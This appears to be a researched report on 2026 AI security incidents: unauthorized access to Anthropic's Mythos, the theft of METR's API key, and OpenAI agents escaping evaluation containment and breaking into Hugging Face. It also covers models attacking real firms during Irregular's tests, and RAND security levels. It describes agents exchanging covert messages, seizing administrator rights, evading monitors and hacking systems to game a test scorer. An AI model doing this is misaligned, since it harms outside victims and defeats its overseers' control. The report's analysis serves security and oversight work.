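Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it one evening to find a way to run code on other people's computers, and had a working attack by morning. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to around 40 other organisations.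 They were to fix flaws in important software before attackers got a comparable model.

### How the group reportedly got in

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (April 21, 2026) relied on documents and on one person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The Next Web reported that the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. This is fairly strong evidence that the group could use the model. How it got in and what it did with the model are less certain, because Bloomberg learned this mainly from the unnamed person.

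Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes the Bloomberg story at length, reports that this person worked for a contractor and had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software. The group collects information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search GitHub and other sites for details that developers have left there. It reportedly learned the format Anthropic used for the online locations of other models from data from the Mercor breach. The group guessed the location of Mythos from that format and used that person's access to reach it.

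Guessing the model's location should not have been enough to gain access, because a server can check whether a credential's owner may use a particular model. The contractor's credential was genuine, but Anthropic presumably had not cleared its owner for Mythos, since otherwise the group would not have needed to guess. The reported route therefore suggests that this check was missing or too permissive. If so, access depended on keeping the location secret, and the location could be guessed because it followed a pattern. The person also told Bloomberg that the group could use "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models", which would point to the same weakness.

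The Next Web called the case a failure of the vendor's security as much as a failure to govern the model. A contractor can allow its staff to share access, or fail to notice it, but the company that runs a model normally decides which credentials the model's servers accept. The vendor might, however, have passed requests to Anthropic through its own system, with its own list of permissions. Neither Anthropic nor Bloomberg has named the vendor or explained how its access worked, so outsiders can't tell how much responsibility each company bears.

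### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor's environment. It said it had found no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. It did not confirm when or how the group got in, whether Mercor's data was used, or whether the group had access to other models. An early "no evidence" statement deserves some caution, since Fireworks made one about its customers' models and datasets in October 2026 and had to revise it a month later.

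Anthropic apparently learned of the problem from Bloomberg. Citizen Digital's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026), from the news agency AFP, carries a statement in which Anthropic mentions only "a report". There is no public sign that Anthropic's own monitoring had caught the group.

Accounts of the timing differ. *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026) dates the group's first access to February, while *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) dates it to "just days after" the limited release. Bloomberg's source said it happened on April 7, the day of the announcement. February cannot be right if the group used data from the Mercor breach, because the intruder did not enter Mercor's systems until March 24.

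The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). The access therefore lasted at least 14 days. Anthropic has presumably ended it since, but does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. The public doesn't know when the access stopped, how many people used it or whether Anthropic's records support the group's account.

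### What the group did with the model

The source told Bloomberg that the group was interested in playing with new models, "not wreaking havoc with them". Members asked Mythos to do tasks such as building simple websites and gave it no prompts about cybersecurity.

The source had an obvious reason to make the group sound harmless, but also said that members chose dull tasks to avoid detection by Anthropic. They seem to have expected Anthropic to watch for suspicious requests rather than unfamiliar users, and for two weeks they were apparently right. A contractor who evaluates models might well ask for a simple website, so the requests alone would not have exposed them. Anthropic had a better chance of noticing that someone had used a credential to reach a model its owner should not have been using.

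If the source was truthful, the group did little direct harm. It never obtained the model's weights, so Anthropic could cut off its access, which Meta could not do to people who had downloaded LLaMA. Criminals with the same access could have used those two weeks to produce attacks. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) pointed out that the group also had the model when CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, did not.

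David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, the model had "already been breached by China". That was a guess. The Discord group had a contractor among its members, and a foreign intelligence service would have had to recruit or deceive someone in a similar position. An intelligence service could probably do that, but nobody has published evidence that one did.

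Suspicion of China came up again in June, over two later models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against cyberattacks and had offered Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to selected organisations. Nolan (2026) wrote in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 reveal restricted information about cyberattacks. The news site Semafor reported that US officials suspected a China-linked group of having used the same technique, but Semafor could not establish the basis for their suspicion. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. Even if the officials were right, the group would have bypassed the safeguards of a public model, not gained access to a restricted one.

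On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing either model to foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for everyone. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that it had been given 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model, too little time to check the nationality of every user. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30.

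### The key stolen from METR

Developers give METR early access to unreleased models and sometimes tell it how they trained them. METR (2026) sorts what it holds into four levels. The lowest covers material it has already published. The second covers unpublished results about public models and the keys for using those models. The third covers unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, and hidden chains of thought (written reasoning that a developer does not show its customers). The highest covers a developer's own secrets, such as training processes, release dates and internal incidents. METR keeps the upper two levels behind tighter barriers and gives researchers more freedom with the lower two.

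In March 2026 a METR researcher who had access only to the lower levels was running AI agents on a personal computer rented from Amazon's cloud service. The researcher controlled them through a web dashboard and meant to protect it with a Google login. An AI tool had written the dashboard's code, which contained a "fail-open" flaw, meaning that if something went wrong with the login check, the program would let everyone in instead of keeping everyone out. The check silently switched off, and the dashboard was open to the internet for several days.

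METR suspects that the attacker was searching public lists of new websites for hastily made ones whose names suggested AI agents. After finding the dashboard, the attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. They also added their own login credential to the machine so that they could return. Over three weeks, they used the key to run public models, consuming credits worth about $600,000. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, the developer had given METR the credits for free, so the sum is the commercial value of the usage, not money that METR lost.

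Several things hid the theft. METR's large experiments often use huge amounts of computing, and its work with unreleased models produces many spurious error messages about exceeding usage limits, so its staff had learned to ignore them. Not all users of METR's usage dashboard could see the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding a limit. METR also received no bill that could have alerted staff, and it could not set a spending limit on that type of key.

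The developer, which METR did not name, could also have noticed the extra usage, because its servers handled every request. But it was METR that raised the alarm, after realising that the usage did not belong to any evaluation. METR then cut off the researcher's access, replaced the keys on the machine, copied the researcher's laptop for investigators and wiped it. Its security consultant, Calif, checked the findings, and METR concluded that the attacker had taken only the one key.

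METR's levels limited the damage because the researcher had no keys to unreleased models that the attacker could take from the machine. The rule on where keys may be kept failed. METR has since tightened its policy on storing its credentials on personal machines, and it now reviews the security of any application a researcher wants to open to the public.

### The attackers who probed METR in May

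In early May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR saw them try stolen passwords on its login pages, scan each new service it put online and send deceptive messages to its staff. The hackers relied heavily on AI agents to search for flaws. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

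METR had made a mistake of its own at around the same time. Its public website, where people can read transcripts of its tests, had a function for searching the underlying database. The function was supposed to return only published material, but a bug let anyone who discovered it read unpublished results too. METR had meant to keep sensitive material out of the database, but some output from sensitive models had got in by accident, so a stranger could in principle have read material from the third of METR's four levels.

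The attackers tried the search function in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything unpublished. To read unpublished material, they would have had to exploit the bug, pick out the sensitive transcripts and download them without causing a single error message, which METR considers highly unlikely. That reasoning is sound if METR's logs were complete, though METR says it has since expanded its logging of database queries.

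METR had taken the search function offline during its first response, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found the bug and told METR, which paid a reward. The attackers did not return to the function after METR restored it.

METR now runs its public websites on separate systems from its internal ones, so a mistake on a public page should no longer expose internal data. It has also hired a head of security and made its credentials expire sooner. It already had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an auditor examines the design of an organisation's security controls at one point in time. Such an audit would have been very unlikely to detect a dashboard that one researcher put on a personal machine.

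METR published this account on August 31, about five months after the theft. It showed the text to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response. The account is still far more informative than Anthropic's statement about Mythos, and it includes embarrassing details that no outsider would have discovered, such as the restored bug. The only outside check on it is Calif's work, which METR paid for.

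### What each extra partner adds to the risk

Outsiders can reach a restricted model through any organisation that has access to it, so small risks add up, as they did with the researchers who received LLaMA. Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the Glasswing companies could probably use Mythos, and said of the leak that "it was bound to happen". By June 2026 Anthropic had expanded the project from about 50 organisations to about 200. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of letting a stranger in over a year, the chance of at least one lapse would be about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200.

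These percentages are only illustrative, because a bank with a large security team is a much harder target than a small contractor. The Discord group reportedly got in through a contractor that helped evaluate models, not through Apple or Google. Evaluators are attractive targets because they may have access to several developers' models, often with the safeguards turned off, and they tend to be much smaller than the developers. METR expected its researchers to experiment freely with public models, and that freedom led to the March theft.

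### Why developers let outsiders in anyway

A developer could remove this risk by giving no outsiders access to its restricted models, but the public would then have only the developer's word about what the models can do. Critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of Mythos, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called its publicity "fear-based marketing". The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model independently, which provided better evidence than Anthropic's own claims could. Jungco reported that Mythos completed a simulated 32-step cyberattack in several of its attempts, a task that would normally take human professionals days.

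One partner, Firefox maker Mozilla, said within two weeks of the announcement that it had used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws. Giving fewer partners access would have reduced the chance of a leak, but it would also have left more software unrepaired by the time similar models became widely available.

Outsiders can find problems that developers miss. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) cites the variety and independence of partners' tests as reasons for using them. The company had found that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth case that the first search missed. Staff came across the overlooked records in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

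The same incidents show the risk of relying on partners. All four happened in test environments that one outside partner had built, and a misconfiguration had connected those environments to the open internet. Claude had been told it was working in a simulation with no internet access.

A warning from Amazon also alerted Anthropic to a weakness in Fable 5 that Anthropic's own tests had evidently not led it to fix. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the trick was narrow, but David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

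On balance, the evidence favours continued outside testing. The known harm from the Mythos and METR cases is small, and a developer can cancel a tester's access as soon as someone notices misuse. But in both cases the misuse lasted at least two weeks, and Anthropic seems to have learned of it from a journalist.

### Safer ways to share a restricted model

Testers can work on the developer's premises. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR spent six days at OpenAI, without payment, investigating the events of July 2026. Working on site leaves fewer sensitive files on the tester's machines but gives the developer more control over what the tester sees. It suits a short investigation better than months of experiments, and a small organisation can't station staff at every developer.

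For longer work, a developer can limit each tester's credential to named models. If Anthropic had done this for its evaluation contractors, the Discord group's correct guess should have produced only an error message. The developer can also cap usage, even when the credits are free. A cap of $5,000 a day on METR's key would have limited three weeks of theft to about $105,000, and the thief would probably have reached the cap on the first day. METR's own heavy experiments would sometimes have reached it too, so the developer would have needed someone available to raise it.

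## Weak controls on OpenAI's research systems and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

METR overlooked the theft of its key partly because its staff had learned to ignore error messages that usually meant nothing. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI received clearer warnings about its own research systems, but it either continued the work that caused them or soon restarted it. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their evaluation environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that, during tests run with the firm Irregular, their models had also reached real companies.

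### What OpenAI knew before it restarted the tests

The tests measured how well models could attack software, so OpenAI switched off the usual safeguards and relied on the evaluation environment to contain the models. Copies of the models worked as agents, able to run programs and pursue a task over many steps. OpenAI meant to keep most of these agents off the internet, but they could still request software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory had an internet connection so that it could fetch the packages.

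According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26, an agent in a training run left a message for other agents in Artifactory on May 12, and by May 26 agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the disallowed internet access. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that it did not yet understand what the messages and access implied for containment.

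On June 26 agents gave themselves administrator rights over Artifactory and created two accounts there. The next day a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test made up of hacking exercises, and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move around the network. Even so, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

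OpenAI has not explained that advice. Staff may have expected a hacking test to look suspicious, but this activity involved a service that many other research jobs used. The two administrator accounts had appeared only the evening before. If responders had checked Artifactory's list of administrators on June 27, they might have discovered the takeover eight days earlier.

Late on July 4, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. While restoring it on July 5, responders found an unauthorised account and other changes, which showed that someone had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with the known weakness blocked. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on July 6 and resumed the tests on July 7.

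OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at the time or understand its significance. The rebuild erased the messages as a side effect. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a post quoted by WIRED that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point".

Other people at OpenAI knew about the messages. One team had seen them in May, and the staff who responded to the June 27 alert had linked it to them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* therefore slightly overstated the case by saying that the company "knew" in late May, because the leaders who most needed the information when the tests restarted apparently did not have it.

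### From the restart to the public announcement

Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. Later that day they set up a new message board. On July 10 an agent found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public and shared them with the other agents. Between July 11 and 13, agents used credentials like these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into its systems.

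Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, according to ComplexDiscovery's comparison of the 2026 cases. Willison reported that the company announced the attack on July 16 and said it did not yet know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, six days after the break-in ended, but the alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. On July 20 investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identified this as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible. The company said so publicly on July 21.

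OpenAI's timeline also shows a slow response on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and at 15:59 they took control of one of the machines running Artifactory. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. They may have needed that time to work out which test was responsible, but a quick way to pause all the tests could have prevented some of the agents' deepest access to OpenAI's systems.

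### How far the agents got

Agents ran their own programs on 41 servers that supported Hugging Face's live service, and gained full control of at least one. They collected credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also modified one private repository, but the change never reached a released product. One agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

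Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it issued a destructive command to the cloud service, it used a setting that only simulated the result. Hugging Face was lucky, since an intruder with the same access could have done far more damage.

Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of research machines. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the 956 secrets included sensor credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents also replaced a trusted file in Artifactory with their own version, though OpenAI found no sign that any other job had used it. The company said the incident did not affect its products or customers' data.

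On the way, the agents took over an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud platform, and stored files in someone's account on a service that OpenAI did not name. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI reported limited use of four outside accounts in all.

Dubach also notes OpenAI's statement that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, played no part in the original attack. The August report is consistent with this, but it also describes a different model from the same family that benefited from the attack without taking part in it. On July 19 that model found a key that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the research network could read, and used it to regain administrator access.

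### Four weaknesses in OpenAI's controls

OpenAI gave many research jobs the same Artifactory credential. The jobs needed it to download packages, but it also let them write files, so agents in separate tests could leave each other messages without exploiting any flaw. Under the rule of least privilege, each job would have had its own credential that could only read approved packages. Separate credentials would also have made it easier to identify a misbehaving job in the logs. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs after July 5, but the rebuilt service still accepted some requests without a login, and the agents sent those instead.

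The environment also had indirect routes to the internet. Blocking a test machine's own connection achieves little if it can still download files through another machine that is connected. OpenAI had two such intermediaries, a package store called Artifactory and a store of web pages called WebCache, and agents misused both on May 26. A developer can avoid this by filling the package store in advance and then disconnecting it, but researchers would then have to wait whenever they needed a new package, which is presumably why OpenAI left the connection open.

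OpenAI did little monitoring of its research work. It already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but used it mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This claim is hard to assess, because OpenAI also says it used hindsight to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour. When Anthropic tried similar software on its own incidents, the software missed the worst of them, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated.

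The failure to pass on warnings probably mattered most. OpenAI's tools and staff detected trouble in May, on June 27 and on July 5, but each group saw only part of the problem, and nobody with the authority to halt the tests seems to have combined their findings. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research company IANS, also identified gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

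### Were unknown software flaws to blame?

OpenAI attributes the incident partly to previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and there is good evidence for this. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, pointed out that JFrog's list of fixes for Artifactory credited OpenAI with finding eight separate flaws. These fixes did not exist at the time of the incident, so no customer could have installed them.

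WIRED wrote that OpenAI had failed to use long-established methods of isolating networks that might have prevented the attack. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy asked why OpenAI was not watching the tests closely if it had signs that agents were attacking Artifactory.

The critics have the better argument. Careful network designers assume that some program will have an unknown flaw. The flaws in Artifactory let agents reach the internet only because OpenAI had put Artifactory between the agents and the internet. By July 6 OpenAI also knew that its agents could discover new flaws in Artifactory, since it had just reported one to JFrog. It still resumed the tests the next day with Artifactory in the same position, which was safe only if the agents could not find another flaw.

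Several steps did not depend on unknown flaws. The agents wrote their first messages with a valid credential, found Hugging Face users' keys in public, and on July 19 took control of an OpenAI machine through a publicly known flaw. OpenAI now says that a developer should never assume any single control is fully robust, which is close to the critics' view.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's conduct matches its developers' intentions) as of security. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and its training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

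This helps explain why agents kept looking for a way out, but it does not excuse the weak containment. Developers isolate experimental models because they cannot yet predict what the models will do. OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour might reasonably fail during a test meant to measure a model's hacking ability without safeguards.

### What OpenAI repaired

On July 20 OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It cut off research jobs' access to Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from that environment. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all jobs using the family of models responsible, but it found another copy still in light use on July 29. It stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25.

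OpenAI now requires risky code to run inside isolated virtual machines, with two independent sets of network restrictions. It is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to all work in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If on-call staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

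The last rule reverses the default of June 27, when the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. If both time limits had applied to the alert of July 19, OpenAI would have paused the tests by about 13:03, 100 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets. The rule will interrupt some tests unnecessarily, especially hacking tests, where much legitimate activity looks like an attack. These interruptions waste computing time and annoy researchers, but a developer can rerun a test.

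Some of the changes were unfinished when OpenAI described them in August. It was still building a tool to halt any type of test across the company and a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. It was still deciding which kinds of behaviour staff must report to senior people and who may order a shutdown. Its review of how staff had handled the earlier warnings was also continuing.

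### Who has checked OpenAI's account

In July, as AI executives called for more detail, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, and OpenAI asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the models' behaviour.

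*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two organisations' review covered only July 7 to 13. The organisations received transcripts from about 1,300 agents, including the models' written reasoning. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. They concluded, contrary to a common explanation, that the agents already knew how to produce the test answers. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

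This is strong evidence about the agents, but it contains little about OpenAI's management. The period it covers began on the day the tests restarted and ended before OpenAI noticed the breach, so it leaves out the missed warnings of May and June, the decision to restart, and the company's response. The public depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own report for information about those events. Forlini also noted that the report omitted the instructions researchers had given the agents and contained much less technical evidence than Hugging Face's.

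State investigations may provide more information. Fifteen states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement's statement that OpenAI "released" the experimental model is misleading, because the main model was for internal research only. Alabama issued a subpoena in August. In November, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware had since done the same.

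OpenAI also faces at least two lawsuits. A public interest law group sued in September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the group's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring obvious signs of an escape and testing dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight". The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the suit singled it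 out for a problem at "every major AI lab".

No court has ruled on these claims. The dates in OpenAI's report at least partly support the allegation about ignored signs. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also quotes the attorney general's phrase "80 known incidents", but without a list of them, outsiders cannot tell how many resembled the Hugging Face attack and how many were minor breaches of test rules.

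### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 23 Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day, it had found three of the four break-ins by Claude models, all in test environments Irregular had built. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

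Anthropic had told Claude that there was no internet connection, and it attributed the connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran within about an hour. In the third, a research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

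The earliest of these three incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The fourth dated from January. Manual checks would probably not have helped much, because the three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs. Someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Checking before the first run whether the machines could reach the internet would have been much quicker and more reliable. Anthropic acknowledged that such checks, or live monitoring of the logs, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

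Anthropic's later account of the incidents was less favourable to the company. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than to model misbehaviour, because Claude seemed to believe that all its targets were simulated. After more analysis, Anthropic wrote that its claims about Claude's beliefs had been too strong. Mythos 5 had tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it kept attacking when researchers replayed the test with stronger hints that it was. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. The July account had mentioned access to a database with several hundred rows, but no deletion.

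Anthropic also widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Outsiders cannot repeat this search, but Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the incident periods and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. This scope is broader than the one-week period OpenAI set for METR's review of OpenAI's case. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, whatever was wrong with the models.

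### What Meta and Irregular have said

Meta confirmed a similar case on August 5. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) reports that Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving a model internet access. The model then exploited a flaw in another company's service.

Other details come from unnamed sources. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed the victim's internal systems. CyberInsider noted that Meta had not named the victim or confirmed which model was involved, and the AI Incident Database also lists the model's identity as unconfirmed. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg two days after the disclosure, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that Meta itself had identified Muse Spark 1.1, though she may have combined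 Meta's statement with the press reports. She also questioned Meta's containment and monitoring, and how it authorised tests with reduced safeguards.

Semafor reported in *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that OpenAI also had an incident with Irregular. Dubach notes that OpenAI said this incident was separate from the Hugging Face intrusion.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular said it had checked that the fictional company's name did not belong to a real one but had missed a little-known website. Because the test environment was connected to the internet, models from several customers attacked that site, and one also went to another site with a similar name. Irregular said this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Its monitoring missed the real attacks because the logs of a hacking test are full of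 apparent ones.

If Irregular is right that the later disclosures concern the same problem, some of the developers' models may have attacked the same company, and counting the announcements may overstate the number of victims. But Irregular also wrote that the issue came from a "single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic described three incidents in three different scenarios, all in Irregular's environments. Irregular may have meant only the scenario that several customers shared. Its statement contains little about the others.

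It is also unclear who left the internet connection on. Irregular calls the access unintentional but also argues that realistic tests sometimes need the internet. That would fit Anthropic's description of a misunderstanding, in which Irregular supplied a connected environment that Anthropic assumed was sealed. Meta blamed Irregular alone. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it were solely responsible, which is the safer policy because the developer decides whether to hand over a model without its safeguards.

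Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before running such models. Irregular plans to agree on the details of each test with its customers in writing and to recheck its fictional names before every run. The written agreement should help more than the name checks, because a fictional company that shares its name with a real one poses little danger if the test machines cannot reach the internet.

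## Standards, outside ratings and duties to report

AI developers have no common security standard. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a variety of government guidance, industry certificates and earlier RAND work. The companies also differed on which abilities make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Two developers can therefore both promise strong security and mean different things. The nearest thing to a shared measure is the scale RAND published in 2024.

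### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and estimated which were feasible for each of five grades of attacker. Each grade has a matching security level, which a system reaches if it can probably stop attackers of that grade. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
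|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Least privilege, a second login check, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by more than one person, an insider threat programme |
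| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights even while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top secret government files |

Costs rise steeply at the higher security levels. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. Spending more on one kind of defence does not make up for neglecting another, because a thief could take a forgotten copy of the weights from an ordinary server without attacking the guarded one.

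The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND described its security levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They cover the theft of model weights, so a company could in principle reach SL3 and still expose its customers' chats. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five levels for training methods.

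### Where developers stand on the scale

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable, and expected developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. It identified urgent measures that developers had not yet fully adopted, including insider threat programmes and realistic attack tests by outside specialists. RAND did not publish a security level for any named company.

Later estimates are informal. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on protecting models that developers use internally, put frontier developers at roughly SL3. It cited measures Anthropic had described publicly, some closer to SL4, but no independent test of any developer's defences.

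The SL3 estimate may be generous. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, although SL2 already requires weights to stay on servers. In 2026 OpenAI let many research jobs share one credential, contrary to the principle of least privilege, which is part of SL1. A system that lacks such basic measures does not qualify for SL3, but the shared credential does not disprove the estimate, because a company may protect its weights much better than its other systems.

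The SL5 Task Force has begun work on the highest level. It brings together more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI developers, chip suppliers and national security specialists, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first version of its standard concentrates on measures such as constructing buildings and buying hardware, which take years to prepare and would come too late if a developer waited until it had a model worth this protection.

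### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025 it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4. The name resembles SL3, but Anthropic wrote its own requirements. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two sets of measures, one to stop people from using models for catastrophic harm and the other to stop them from stealing the weights. The second set requires two people to authorise access to the weights and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

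Capping a connection's bandwidth slows someone stealing model weights far more than an ordinary user. At 10 megabits per second, a million words of answers, or about 6 megabytes, would take five seconds to send, while a 2-terabyte model would take more than 18 days. These figures are illustrative, and a real service with many customers needs a higher cap. A thief could also compress the weights first or use several connections at once. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others ineffective.

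According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic enforces its limit in the network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. An intruder who gained control of the network equipment might be able to raise a software limit, but would have to get into the building to raise a physical one.

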